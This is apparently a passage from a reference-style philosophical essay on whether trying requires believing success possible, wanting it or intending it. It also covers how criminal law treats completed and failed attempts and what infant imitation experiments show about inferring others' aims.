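Mary was trying to turn on the light, even though the bulb was dead and the hall stayed dark. Most people who heard this would also assume that she wanted the light on, intended to turn it on and thought she could. If trying to do something requires these attitudes, we can infer them from the fact that someone tried. Otherwise we need separate evidence for each of them.

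Frederick Adams thinks that trying to do something requires wanting to do it, intending to do it and not believing it impossible. Ludwig agrees that trying requires intending, but thinks people can try to do what they believe impossible. Holguín and Lederman reject all three requirements. They call their view of trying "Cartesian", after Descartes's remark that the will is so free that nothing can constrain it.

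### Trying the impossible

People often try to do things they don't expect to do. They try to win the lottery or guess the combination of a safe, knowing that they will almost certainly fail. So trying can't require believing that one will succeed, or even that one probably will. But perhaps a person has to think that she *might* succeed.

Holguín and Lederman deny this too. Their main example is someone in front of a brick wall who is certain that it won't fall, however hard she pushes. They think she can still try to push it over, for exercise or to prove that she isn't strong enough. They also describe someone who knows that it is impossible to divide a 60-degree angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass. She might still try, in front of a class or to see how close she can get.

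Adams replies that such people only act as if they were trying. McGinn similarly thinks that someone who believes he can't jump to the moon can't try to jump there, though he can try to jump part of the way or act the part of someone trying to jump there. McGinn adds that even walking down the street requires believing that walking is possible, so people who wrongly think they are paralysed won't walk.

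It seems that people can try to do things they are certain they can't do. Suppose that an injection that paralysed Mary's arm has worn off, but she is certain that the arm is still paralysed. A nurse asks her to try to raise it. Mary says "I can't, but I'll show you", and her arm goes up. If she couldn't have tried, then either she didn't raise her arm or she raised it without trying. It seems better to say that she tried and was wrong about her arm. Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, likewise holds that someone with nerve damage can try to move an arm that he believes he can't move, if he has a reason to try.

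Holguín and Lederman have three replies to Adams. First, if the wall fell over, it would be strange for the woman to say "I wasn't trying to push it over, I was only acting as if I was." She would more naturally say that she was trying, but only because she was sure she couldn't do it. And if she had been demonstrating the wall's strength to the shareholders of the company that built it, merely pretending to try would have been fraud.

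Second, anyone who is trying as hard as she can is trying, and we often tell people to try as hard as they can even when everybody knows they will fail. Third, Adams needs to explain why we would use "try" loosely for "act as if trying" when we don't use other verbs that way. Nobody would say the woman has decided to push the wall over, although she could act as if she had.

The charge of fraud is an objection only to the claim that she is pretending. Adams could better describe her as pushing with all her might to show that the wall won't fall, a description Ludwig mentions in a similar case about a boulder. That isn't pretending, and the shareholders would have no complaint.

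But this description is less convincing when the task takes skill. Suppose a locksmith wants to show that nobody can pick a certain lock. She makes each movement because it is the sort of movement that opens locks, and she would change her approach if she felt something give. Adams could say that she is doing whatever would open the lock if anything could, but then it is hard to see what more trying to open it would require.

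Ludwig describes a sedentary office worker who has never played softball. Someone insists that he could hit a ball over 50 metres if he only tried. To prove that he can't, he swings as hard as he can, and the ball travels 55 metres. Further swings show that it was no accident. It seems that he tried to hit the ball that far and did so intentionally, although he had believed he couldn't.

Ludwig also discusses a short story by Lawrence Sargent Hall, in which the rising tide traps a fisherman on a ledge with his son and nephew. The fisherman lifts his son onto his shoulders and means to hold him there "through a thousand tides". On Ludwig's reading, the fisherman knows that he and his son will drown, yet he is trying to save the boy. It would misrepresent the story to say that he was only going through the motions.

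This example is less useful as evidence than the softball game. The fisherman tells his son to kick off his boots and swim for the island if he falls, so perhaps he hasn't ruled out the boy's survival. Even if he has ruled it out, he has a reason to hold the boy up for a few more minutes, and Adams could say that this is what he is trying to do.

### What makes something a try at the impossible?

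Ludwig takes another of Adams's arguments more seriously. Adams says that a person can't be trying to end world hunger by making coffee in his kitchen, because the person believes that making coffee has no chance of ending it. Anyone who thinks people can try to do what they believe impossible needs another explanation.

Ludwig first points out that Adams's answer doesn't go far enough. Suppose someone intends to hit a softball 50 metres but just holds the bat out over the plate. Even if he thinks the ball has a slight chance of bouncing off the bat and flying that far, he isn't trying to hit it 50 metres.

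In Ludwig's view, to try to do something, a person must think of what she is doing as designed to achieve her end. He draws an analogy with a defective wrench, which still counts as a wrench because it is close enough to one that works, while a steel ball doesn't, even if it came from the same factory. Similarly, someone who thinks his battery is too weak to start the car can still try to start it by turning the key, but perhaps he can't if he thinks the car has no engine. Whether he can try depends on how different things would have to be from how he believes they are for turning the key to work. By this standard, sending thirty dollars to UNICEF can be an attempt to end world hunger, but making coffee can't.

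Holguín and Lederman note that trying to trisect an angle is a problem for this account. There is no possible situation in which the teacher could trisect the angle with her straightedge and compass, yet her attempt can clearly be better or worse. Ludwig could perhaps appeal to how close her drawing comes to a trisection, but then he would no longer be asking what would have to change for her to succeed.

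Ludwig adds a principle of least resistance: other things being equal, a person who is trying to do something must take what she believes to be the most effective means available. Someone who has to give a lecture in thirty minutes and sets out on foot, leaving his car at home, probably isn't trying to get there on time. The principle fits this case, but Holguín and Lederman give exceptions. An excellent tennis player may try to beat a weak opponent while playing with her own worse hand. Someone who knows that a wall has a weak section may try to push the wall over at the strong section, to show that it will fall only at the weak one.

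So Adams is right that not just anything can count as trying to achieve a given end. But it seems enough that the agent sees some connection between the action and the end, and she can see one while being certain that she will fail.

### Trying without wanting to succeed

The woman at the wall may not want it to fall, since it might kill her. She is willing to push only because she is sure it won't fall. Holguín and Lederman conclude that trying doesn't require wanting, but this example is controversial even among people who accept that conclusion. Mele (1994) accepts the conclusion in *Desiring to Try* but finds such examples unpersuasive. He rejects one in which a woman supposedly tries to shatter her prized shatter-proof widget to prove to a friend that it won't shatter.

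Mele instead uses the example of Belton, who is working on a chess problem but thinks he probably won't solve it and doesn't care whether he does. In Ludwig's simpler adaptation of Mele's argument, someone offers to pay you a million euros for trying to run a five-minute mile, whether or not you manage it. You have an excellent reason to try, but the money gives you no reason to succeed. Hornsby (1995), in *Reasons for trying*, also separates a person's reasons for trying to do something from her reasons for doing it, and argues that she can try without wanting to succeed.

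In *Trying, Desire, And Desiring to Try*, Adams (1994) thinks that we can't identify an attempt without a desire to succeed. Suppose Dave throws out a pack of cigarettes. He may be trying to quit smoking, or protesting against the manufacturer and planning to buy another brand. According to Adams, throwing out the pack is part of an attempt to quit only if Dave does it because he wants to quit. The desire motivates the attempt, guides it and makes it an attempt to do that particular thing.

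Adams also argues that Belton does want to solve the problem, because he would stop making moves once he realised he had solved it. People normally stop pursuing something, at least for a while, when they know they have it, and Adams takes this to be a mark of desire.

The argument about stopping isn't very convincing. Once Belton has solved the problem, he has nothing left to try to solve, so he would stop whether or not he cared about the solution. Dave's case is harder to answer, because something must make Belton's moves an attempt to solve the problem and not just a way of passing the time. But they could be an attempt because he chooses each move on the grounds that it might lead to a solution, and he can do that for the sake of money, practice or politeness.

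Adams might answer that being guided by a goal in this way is all he means by wanting it. Then everyone who tries wants to succeed, but in a sense that tells us little. We couldn't infer that Belton would be pleased to solve the problem or sorry to fail. (Adams later accepted that someone may want to *try* to quit smoking without wanting to quit, for example because people keep nagging him. He still denied that such a person could genuinely make the attempt.)

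Holguín and Lederman offer a case in which success is possible and the agent has reason to avoid it. You are playing chess with a friend who has a 99% chance of winning. She would be devastated to lose, or to notice that you weren't trying your hardest, and she is very good at noticing. You enjoy the game and don't otherwise mind who wins. If you hold back, she will almost certainly be upset, but if you try your hardest, the chance of upsetting her is only about 1%. So you should try to win, although there seems to be no sense in which you want to win.

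Suppose that halfway through the game you unexpectedly see a way to force checkmate, and you are fairly sure that your friend hasn't seen it. You would now have good reason to play something else, whereas somebody who wanted to win would be delighted. This suggests that you never wanted to win. But you could still have been trying to, because people often stop trying when circumstances change. A man who turns back on the way to a party after hearing that his ex-wife is there was trying to get to the party until then. Likewise, you were trying to win as long as that was the best way to spare your friend's feelings. So you can be trying to do something whether or not you would carry on if success came within reach.

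### Trying without intending to succeed

If these examples work, they probably also show that a person can try to do something without intending to do it. Many philosophers think that nobody can intend what she is certain won't happen, and that intending something involves wanting it in some sense. If they are right, the woman at the wall doesn't intend to push it over, and you don't intend to beat your friend.

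Ludwig accepts that these people are trying, at least in principle, and concludes that they must have the corresponding intentions. He thinks the woman can rationally intend to push the wall over if intending serves some purpose other than success. She has a good reason to try, and since she can't try without intending, she also has a good reason to intend.

Ludwig compares this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, the subject of Mele's *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992). A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money will arrive in the morning, and you don't have to drink anything to keep it. The offer gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it.

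The comparison may help Ludwig's opponents more. The drinking case is puzzling because it seems very hard to intend to drink, even for the money, when you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to do it. Yet nobody finds it hard to start running when someone offers a million euros for trying. If trying to run a five-minute mile required intending to run one, we might expect the two offers to be equally hard to accept. Ludwig could answer that the runner's reason to intend lasts throughout the run, whereas the drinker's will be gone before it is time to drink.

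Ludwig also has to explain why nobody says "I intend to push the wall over" while certain that it won't move. He appeals to conversational implicature: people usually intend only what they think they have some chance of doing, so the remark would misleadingly suggest that the speaker thinks she has a chance. But a speaker can usually take back such a suggestion, and "I intend to push it over, though I know I can't" still sounds wrong, while "I'm going to try to push it over, though I know I can't" sounds fine. This is some evidence that the difference lies in what "intend" and "try" mean.

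Adams and Mele disagree about Belton's case in a similar way. Mele expects Adams to say that Belton intends to solve the problem because Belton is settled on doing his best to solve it. Mele denies that this is enough. He holds that people don't intend to do what they believe they probably won't do, and that an intention includes some motivation to succeed, which Belton lacks.

### Two missiles and one prize

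The best-known argument for separating trying from intending comes from Bratman (1984), *Two Faces of Intention*, and doesn't require anyone to be indifferent to success. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, guiding a missile at a target with each hand. Both targets are hard to hit, and there is a reward for hitting either. She knows she can't hit both, because the games are linked and shut down if both missiles are about to hit at once. She decides that aiming at both still gives her the best chance of a reward, and she hits target 1.

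Bratman mainly wants to show that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He thinks the player hit target 1 intentionally, because she wanted to hit it, guided her missile by watching it and succeeded through skill. His argument can be applied to trying as follows.

1. The player is trying to hit target 1, and she is also trying to hit target 2.
2. She knows that she can't hit both.
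3. It is irrational to intend each of two things that one knows one can't do together.
4. She isn't being irrational.
5. So she doesn't intend to hit target 1 and also intend to hit target 2.
6. Her attitudes to the two targets are alike, so she intends to hit each of them or neither.
7. So she intends to hit neither, although she is trying to hit each.

She is making two separate attempts and hopes that one of them will succeed. Premise 1 doesn't mean that she is trying to hit both targets. She might intend to try to hit each target, to hit each if she can, or just to hit one of the two.

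Premise 3 depends on Bratman's view of what intentions are for. People use them to make plans, and a plan is useless if its parts can't all be carried out. Desires don't have to fit together in this way. Someone who knows she doesn't have time to both play basketball and finish a paper this afternoon can reasonably want to do both, but she can't reasonably intend to do both.

Ludwig raises two objections. The first is that guiding a missile towards a target isn't the same as trying to hit that target. Suppose the rules were different, so that the player won only by hitting both targets. She would still guide each missile separately. But if she hit only target 1, Ludwig thinks, nothing she was trying to do would have succeeded, because she was trying to hit the pair. So in Bratman's game, she may be trying only to hit one target or the other.

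It isn't clear that Ludwig is right about the changed game. If someone asked the player what she was doing with her left hand, "trying to hit this one" would be a natural answer. Hitting target 1 was a means to hitting both, so she could succeed in hitting it and still lose. Bratman also contrasts his player with someone who fires one gun at two targets that stand close together. That person is just trying to hit one or the other. The player with two missiles adjusts each to a particular target, and stops because she sees she has hit that target.

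Ludwig's second objection is that rationality requires our tryings, like our intentions, to be consistent. He argues that trying and intending both aim at changing the world, so if it is irrational to intend two things that can't both happen, it is also irrational to try to do both. Premise 1 would then be false of any rational player.

But people do try to achieve incompatible things, often for good reasons. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true may spend a year trying to prove it and trying to refute it, working on whichever seems more promising that day. She knows she can't succeed at both. Ludwig could say that she is only trying to settle the question. She is trying to settle it, but it would be odd to deny that she was trying to prove the conjecture on Monday, or to call her irrational for working on a counterexample on Tuesday.

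Another response keeps Ludwig's link between trying and intending but rejects premise 3. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, suggests a weaker rule that would allow this. Under this rule, if you intend one thing, you mustn't also intend a second if you believe that *intending* the second would itself prevent the first. The player doesn't believe this, because intending to hit target 1 doesn't guarantee that she will hit it. If target 1 were so easy that she was bound to hit it once she intended to, the rule would forbid her to intend to hit both.

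Núñez argues only that this rule is available to people who think the player may intend to hit each target, not that it is correct. The rule fits her conduct well, but it fits Bratman's account of planning less well. If Mary tells Tom that she intends to spend Saturday in Paris, he can arrange to water her plants. He couldn't arrange much if she also intended to spend Saturday at home. The player's attempts don't support other plans in this way, so she shouldn't promise Tom the prize for target 1 and his wife the prize for target 2.

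Bratman therefore seems to have a good case if intentions are what people plan around. Someone who uses "intend" for any goal a person is actively pursuing can still say that the player intends to hit each target. But the claim that someone who is trying also intends to succeed is less informative when "intend" is used that way.

The dispute affects both deflationary accounts of trying. On Ludwig's account, "she tried to push the wall over" means that she did something with the intention of pushing it over. If she tried without that intention, the account is wrong. Ruben's conditional theory has a similar difficulty. It explains trying by what a person with the same desires would have done if nothing had stopped her, but the woman at the wall would have stopped pushing if she had felt it move.

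### When the reasons coincide

Holguín and Lederman think philosophers have linked trying so closely to wanting and intending because people usually want and intend to do what they try to do. In the exceptions, the agent has reasons for trying that aren't reasons for succeeding, such as exercise, money or concern for a friend's feelings. For the remaining cases, they tentatively propose that if a rational person tries to do something, and all her reasons for trying are also reasons for doing it, then she thinks she might succeed, and she wants and intends to succeed.

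Mary's attempt to turn on the light fits this easily. She tried because she wanted to see where she was going, which was also a reason to turn it on. So we can infer that she wanted the light on, intended to turn it on and wasn't certain that the bulb was dead.

The principle doesn't apply to the fisherman, so he isn't an exception to it. He tried to save his son because he loved him, although Ludwig thinks he knew he would fail. But Ludwig also says that it would have been ignoble not to try, which gave the fisherman a reason to try even if success was impossible.

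The principle doesn't let us infer what a person wants just from the fact that she is trying. We first have to know why she is trying, and by then we may already know what she wants. Someone who pushes a wall for exercise may look like someone who hopes to knock it down. The inference is safest when we have no sign that trying would be worthwhile for its own sake or for its side effects. Holguín and Lederman doubt that the exceptions are rare among adults, who can think about the effects of trying as well as the effects of succeeding. They give the example of telling someone to try to count to a million to help him fall asleep. They suspect that trying is a more reliable sign of belief, desire and intention in many other animals.

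The part of the principle about intending has a further problem. Bratman's player is rational, and her only reason for trying to hit each target is the reward for hitting it. So the principle implies that she intends to hit each one, which Bratman denies. Anyone who accepts his argument must either drop the part about intending or limit it to people who aren't also trying to do something incompatible. The part about wanting doesn't have this problem, since the player can want to hit each target while knowing that she can't hit both.

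## Can a person who completed a crime also have attempted it?

Attempting a crime is usually itself a crime. Suppose prosecutors charge a man only with attempted theft, and the evidence shows that he stole the goods. If attempts have to fail, he isn't guilty of attempted theft, and he can't be convicted of theft because he wasn't charged with it. So he could avoid conviction by proving that he stole the goods. Courts have therefore had to decide whether someone who committed a crime can also have attempted it.

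### The laundromat robbery

The leading American decision on this problem is the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Lightfoot v. State* (1976). In January 1972, three armed men took $90 from a laundromat in Baltimore. Witnesses identified Thomas Lightfoot as one of them, and a jury convicted him of attempted armed robbery, though not of armed robbery. He appealed, arguing that the evidence showed a completed robbery and therefore no attempt.

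He had some support for this. The same court had twice listed failure among the things prosecutors must prove to establish an attempt. Courts in Alabama, Colorado and Georgia had concluded that a person who completes a crime can't be guilty of attempting it. But the Maryland judges upheld his conviction. They said that nothing in their earlier cases had depended on the remark about failure, and they adopted the rule most other states followed. They also quoted a complaint from a District of Columbia case that the opposite rule lets a defendant go free because he is "too guilty".

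The judges relied heavily on the legal scholar R. Perkins. One of his arguments concerns cases where nobody knows whether the crime succeeded. Suppose witnesses agree that a man reached into a woman's bag to steal her purse, but disagree about whether he got it. The jury can't convict him of theft unless it is sure he succeeded. If failure were an element of attempt, it couldn't convict him of attempted theft either, unless it was sure he failed. It would have to acquit him of both, although nobody doubts that he tried.

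Perkins also suggested that a mistake had led lawyers to require that an attempt fail. In the old English law, an attempt was a misdemeanour even if the crime attempted was a felony. Felonies and misdemeanours were tried so differently that prosecutors couldn't charge both in one indictment, and if a single act was both, the misdemeanour "merged" into the felony. Courts couldn't convict a successful felon of the attempt, but only because this rule applied to misdemeanours in general. If Perkins is right, lawyers made the kind of mistake that Grice found in philosophers. They noticed that people had no occasion to speak of an attempt when the crime succeeded, and concluded that an attempt has to fail.

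### Where attempts did have to fail

Some legislatures made failure part of the offence. An Illinois statute punished anyone who attempted a crime "but fails, or is intercepted or prevented in its execution". In 1921, the state's supreme court held that evidence of a completed larceny couldn't support a conviction for attempted larceny under this statute. In 1961, Illinois adopted a new code that required only an intention to commit a specific offence and a "substantial step" towards committing it. The court then upheld a conviction for attempted bribery in 1974, even though the evidence might have shown a completed bribery. *Lightfoot v. State* (1975), the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland decision that Lightfoot appealed, describes both the new code and the 1974 ruling.

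Kansas and North Dakota had also made failure an element of attempt by statute, while California and other states had legislated the opposite. A few American statutes and decisions make failure an essential element, according to *§ 27.02 General Principles* in a criminal-law textbook.

In England, the *Criminal Procedure Act, 1851* allowed a jury to convict a defendant of attempting the crime charged if it appeared that he "did not complete" it. Under *Part I Felony and Misdemeanour* of the Criminal Law Act 1967, a jury may convict a defendant of an attempt even if the evidence shows that he completed the crime, provided he was charged on indictment with the attempt and not with the full offence. The judge can instead discharge the jury so that prosecutors can charge the full offence.

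### Did the successful robber try?

Some of the reasons for these rules have little to do with trying. When Michigan's supreme court upheld a conviction for attempted bribery in 1928, it conceded that such a verdict "may be illogical" if the evidence shows a completed crime. But it thought the defendant had no right to complain about being convicted of less than he deserved. Someone who believes that attempts always fail could accept this reasoning.

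Other courts made claims about attempts themselves. The Supreme Court of Iowa held that anyone who commits an offence "necessarily attempted" to commit it, and the Maryland judges quoted this passage with approval. The Iowa court's claim is the matching form of the ubiquity thesis, applied to crimes. The Supreme Court of Indiana reasoned that a criminal's conduct and intent are the same whether or not he succeeds, which is much like the argument about Mary and the dead bulb.

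The Iowa court's claim is too strong, because people can commit some crimes without intending to. If a robber's gun goes off by accident and kills someone, he may be guilty of murder under what American lawyers call the felony murder rule. In *Bruce v. State* (1989), Maryland's highest court held that there is no crime of attempted felony murder, because an attempt requires a specific intent and felony murder requires no intent to kill. So this robber has committed murder without attempting it. The ubiquity thesis concerns only what people do intentionally, so his case isn't a counterexample to it.

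*Lightfoot* shows only that a person can attempt something and succeed. Wittgenstein's followers already accept this, so the decision does not support the thesis. They could add that robbing a laundromat at gunpoint is difficult and uncertain enough to involve trying on their view.

An easy crime would be a better test. Suppose a shop assistant alone at night takes a twenty-pound note from an open till. Under the rule in *Lightfoot*, it seems a court could convict him of attempted theft, and the ease of the theft would hardly be a defence. This is some evidence that "attempt" has a use without a doubt-or-difficulty condition. But it is weak evidence about the ordinary use of "try", because legislatures and judges can give "attempt" whatever meaning suits the purposes of criminal law. Illinois, for example, changed its legal definition of "attempt" in 1961, which is no reason to think that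 what counts as trying in the ordinary sense changed there too.

### Attempts without trying

The legal meaning of "attempt" sometimes covers people who weren't trying to commit the crime. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff discusses a woman who bought a video recorder that she wrongly believed was stolen. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, she is guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods. But she wanted a recorder, not specifically a stolen one. As Duff points out, her purchase didn't fail just because the recorder wasn't stolen.

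Lawyers also distinguish direct from oblique intention. A person directly intends a result if he acts to bring it about, as an end or a means. He obliquely intends it if he acts for some other purpose but is virtually certain that the result will follow. If a man puts a bomb on a cargo plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the crew will almost certainly die, he directly intends to destroy the cargo and obliquely intends to kill the crew.

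If the bomb fails to explode, has the bomber attempted to kill the crew? The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, originally proposed that attempts should require an "actual intent", but its draft criminal code of 1989 defined intention more broadly. Under that code, Duff explains, someone who knows that his action will cause serious injury "in the ordinary course of events" would be guilty of attempting to cause it if no injury followed. The bomber would therefore have attempted to injure the crew, though he was no more trying to injure them than the chairman was trying to harm the environment.

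Scots law has gone further still. In *Cawthorne*, a man who fired shots that killed nobody was guilty of attempted murder because his recklessness would have made him a murderer if someone had died. English law requires an intention to kill for attempted murder, but not for murder.

Duff thinks there is a strong case for the Scottish rule if criminal liability should depend only on a person's choices. Suppose two people recklessly throw rubbish off a roof, and one of them injures a passer-by. In English law, that person is guilty of wounding and the other isn't guilty of attempted wounding, although the difference between them is luck. But even if both should be convicted, it would be odd to say that either was trying to wound anyone.

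### Trying without an attempt

In other cases, a person may be trying to commit a crime without having gone far enough for a legal attempt. The 1981 Act requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", so naked trying is not enough. A paralysed patient who tries to hit a nurse, but whose arm doesn't move, hasn't committed attempted assault.

A person can also do a great deal toward a crime without legally attempting it. In *Regina v Campbell* (1991), the police had seen a man lurking near a post office in a crash helmet and sunglasses. He came back with an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier, and the police arrested him within a yard of the post office. He admitted he had meant to rob it, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because everything he had done was still preparation.

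Ludwig counts only steps that belong to the action itself as trying, and he might agree with the court that walking up to a building isn't part of robbing it. If so, the man wasn't yet trying to rob the post office. But on the minimal reading of "try" that Holguín and Lederman find attractive, he had probably been trying for some time.

### Yaffe's guiding commitments

Yaffe (2014), in *Criminal Attempts*, argues that when we prohibit people from doing something, we implicitly prohibit them from trying to do it. He therefore thinks that a theory of trying should tell courts what to look for, although he denies that either of two ordinary notions of trying is quite the one that the law needs. On his account, a person attempts a crime if two conditions hold for every element of it:

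1. Her intention commits her to that element. Either the element is part of what she intends, or it would be present if her intention played its proper causal role.
2. That commitment guides what she does.

Yaffe discusses Ronald Decker, who paid $5,000 to have his sister killed, not knowing that the supposed hitman was an undercover police officer. A California court convicted Decker of attempted murder because he had performed "slight acts" towards the killing. Yaffe finds this phrase uninformative. He would say that Decker's intention committed him to his sister's death and guided him in making the payment.

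An intention can also commit someone to things she doesn't aim at. If a thief intends to drive away a particular car, the fact that it belongs to a neighbour may not be part of her plan, but she will have taken a neighbour's car if she carries the plan out.

Neither condition requires failure, so someone who carries out an intention to commit a crime will normally have attempted it too. Yaffe explains guidance partly by the conditional that the person would commit the crime if she kept the ability and opportunity, didn't bungle it and didn't change her mind. This is close to Ruben's theory of trying, as Ruben notes.

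Duff, in *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*, objects that Yaffe's account is too broad. A man decides to rob a shop but thinks he isn't fit enough. He plans to buy a new breakfast cereal that he believes will make him strong, so he struggles with the jammed door of his wardrobe to get the shoes he needs to go out. He is committed to every element of robbery, and this commitment is guiding him. Yaffe's account therefore implies that he is already trying to rob the shop. Duff thinks this description is false, not just incomplete.

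Yaffe accepts that the man is trying but denies that a court should convict him. People open wardrobes for many reasons, so opening one is poor evidence of an intention to rob. In Yaffe's view, the law requires an act because acts provide evidence of trying. Duff thinks the act is part of the wrong itself, so someone who has only begun to prepare has done less to deserve punishment, however certain we are of his plans.

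The *Campbell* decision fits Duff's view better. The gun, the note and the man's confession were very good evidence of what he meant to do, but the court still found that he had only been preparing. Yaffe could reply that the court was wrong, and many people would agree about a robber a yard from the door. But even if we could read the mind of the man at the wardrobe, it is hard to believe that he would deserve a robber's punishment. Duff admits that he can't draw a sharp line between preparation and attempt, and he doubts that there is one.

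### Why it matters whether the shot hits

Courts typically punish failed attempts less severely than completed crimes. In Duff's example, Pat and Jill each shoot at someone, intending to kill. Jill kills her victim, but Pat misses because her victim happens to move. Each did all she could to kill, so it may seem unjust to punish Jill more severely because of luck.

The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth supported this complaint with a theory of action on which, strictly speaking, people act only by trying. On that theory, Pat and Jill performed the same action, and the death was not part of what Jill did. Duff rejects the theory. But even Hornsby's claim that actions are tries doesn't support Ashworth's conclusion about punishment. If Jill's trying to kill was the same event as her killing someone, then her trying was a killing and Pat's trying was not.

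Duff argues that what people do, and not just what they try to do, helps to determine what they are answerable for. He describes a man who shoots at his enemy, believes he has killed him and is horrified, then finds that the shot missed and his enemy only fainted. "Thank God," he may cry, "I didn't kill him." He is relieved for his enemy, but also for himself, because he isn't a murderer. He still has to repent of the attempt, but he has a second chance not to kill him.

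This seems right about what the man has to feel guilty about, but it doesn't show that he deserves a lighter sentence. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone may be just as relieved, but he would be wrong to conclude that he had driven less recklessly than if he had hit someone. Duff needs a further premise, which he takes from his theory of punishment. He thinks courts should use sentences to tell the offender and everyone else what wrong he did, and if they sentenced Pat and Jill alike, they would imply that it didn't matter whether anyone died. People who think punishment should depend only on what an offender could control will reject this premise.

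Duff's view is compatible with the decision in *Lightfoot*. Jill both attempted and committed murder, but convicting her only of the attempt would leave out the death. Lightfoot's conviction likewise left out the fact that the robbers got the money. This omission may not have affected his sentence, because Maryland's statute set the same penalty for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery.

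## What does an outcome show about what a person was trying to do?

To convict someone of an attempt, a court has to decide what he was aiming at, and it may have little evidence except what he did and what resulted. Most people are usually in the same position with one another. Suppose Tom is in the street when the light comes on in Mary's hall. How much can he infer from this about what she was trying to do?

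### What follows from what

Strictly speaking, the fact that the light is on doesn't show what Mary was trying to do. A timer might have turned it on. Even if Mary did, she may have done so by accident, catching the switch with her shoulder as she leaned on the wall to take off her shoes. Or, if the same switch also controls a heater, she may have wanted only the heat, with the light as a side effect.

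Tom can conclude more if he learns that she turned on the light intentionally. If the matching form of the ubiquity thesis is true, she was trying to turn it on. Under the restricted version, he can conclude this only if he also rules out that she merely put up with the light because she wanted the heater on. Under the general form, he can conclude only that she was trying to do something, and without any form of the thesis he can't conclude even that.

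Conversely, Tom can know that Mary was trying to turn on the light without knowing whether it came on. Even if he knows both that she was trying to turn it on and that it came on, he can't conclude that she turned it on intentionally. She may have reached for the switch in the dark, tripped over the cat and hit the switch with her elbow as she fell. In that case she was trying to turn on the light and did turn it on, but only by accident.

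We can't deduce a person's aim from an outcome. The best we can do is choose the hypothesis that best explains what we have observed, which Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call abduction in *Inferring Latent Intentions*.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Successful actions are a poor test of whether an observer has noticed somebody's aim. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs, explains that if a person wants to open a box and opens it, the aim and the result match, so we can't tell which one an observer is responding to. Researchers therefore test observers with actions that fail.

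The best-known experiment of this kind is in Meltzoff (1995), *Understanding the Intentions of Others*. Meltzoff tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys built for the purpose, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard enough and a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pushed with a stick. Ten children watched an adult do the intended thing with each toy three times. Ten others watched him fail three times. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He said nothing about failing, and his face didn't show it. Another ten watched him handle the toys in other ways, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had twenty seconds with each toy.

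The children who had seen only failures did the intended action in 80% of trials, and those who had seen it done did it in 76%, compared with 20% and 24% in the two control groups. The children who had seen failures were also about as quick as those who had seen successes, and Meltzoff saw no sign that they found the action by trial and error. The children were old enough to copy pointless movements, since nine of the ten who had watched the adult handle the toys in other ways copied at least one of his actions.

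To test whether the movements alone had suggested the result, Meltzoff built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slipped off the end, much as the adult's hands had. Of thirty children who watched a person do this, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10% of another thirty who watched the device, although both groups had watched closely. The difference may not have been because the device was a machine. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review, reports that infants as young as six and a half months can identify the goals of a humanoid robot, so perhaps the pincers just didn't look enough like someone acting.

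Meltzoff left open whether the children thought the adult had an intention, a state of mind that explained his movements, or saw only that his pulling had a goal, without thinking about his mind. "He was trying to pull it apart" would be a natural report of either.

### Did the children learn about the adult or about the toys?

Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (2002), report that Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated Meltzoff's result with 18-month-olds in 1999, but found that 12-month-olds seldom performed the intended action after seeing failures. They offer another explanation of Meltzoff's result, which is that a child who sees a loop fall beside a prong may notice that the loop would fit over the prong, and hang it there without any idea of what the adult was trying to do.

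To test this, they added two conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult, and the children saw only how each toy looked before and after the intended act. In the other, the adult held the parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and put them back. The dumbbell was already in one piece, so the adult held it still. Each group again had ten children. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the children performed the intended act, with Meltzoff's figures for comparison.

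| What the children saw | 1995, aged 18 months | 2002, aged 19 months | 2002, aged 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| The adult failing | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| The toys before and after | not tested | 48% | 39% |
| The parts close together | not tested | not tested | 48% |
| The adult handling the toys in other ways | 20% | 25% | not tested |

The children who saw failures did not do reliably better than those who saw only the toys before and after, or the parts close together. Huang and colleagues also looked at what each child did first. The 19-month-olds began with the intended act in 60% of trials after seeing a success, but in only 32% after seeing a failure. If the children knew what the adult was trying to do, it is puzzling that they so often began with something else. In a later study, Huang and Charman (2005) found that infants did about as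 well after a video of the objects moving as after one that emphasised how objects move in unsuccessful attempts.

These results show that children can sometimes work out the intended act from the toys, so Meltzoff's first experiment doesn't prove that they understood the adult's aim. But we can't conclude that children ignore aims, because experiments with ten children in a group can easily miss a moderate difference, and the 19-month-olds who saw the toys before and after didn't do reliably better than the control group either. An adult who holds a loop in front of a prong also looks about to hang it up, so that condition may have revealed an aim. And if movement and contact were enough, it is hard to see why the pincers had so little effect.

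In 2005, Tanya Behne and colleagues used a method that didn't require infants to do anything with a toy. An adult repeatedly handed toys to an infant across a table, but occasionally didn't hand one over. Sometimes she was unwilling to and teased the infant with the toy, and sometimes she was unable to, for instance because she dropped it. From the age of nine months, infants were more impatient with the unwilling adult, reaching for the toy or looking away more, but six-month-olds didn't show this difference. The older infants can't have been reacting only to the outcome, since they got no toy in either case, but they may have been reacting to the teasing itself, because the adult's movements weren't quite the same.

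### Working backwards from conduct

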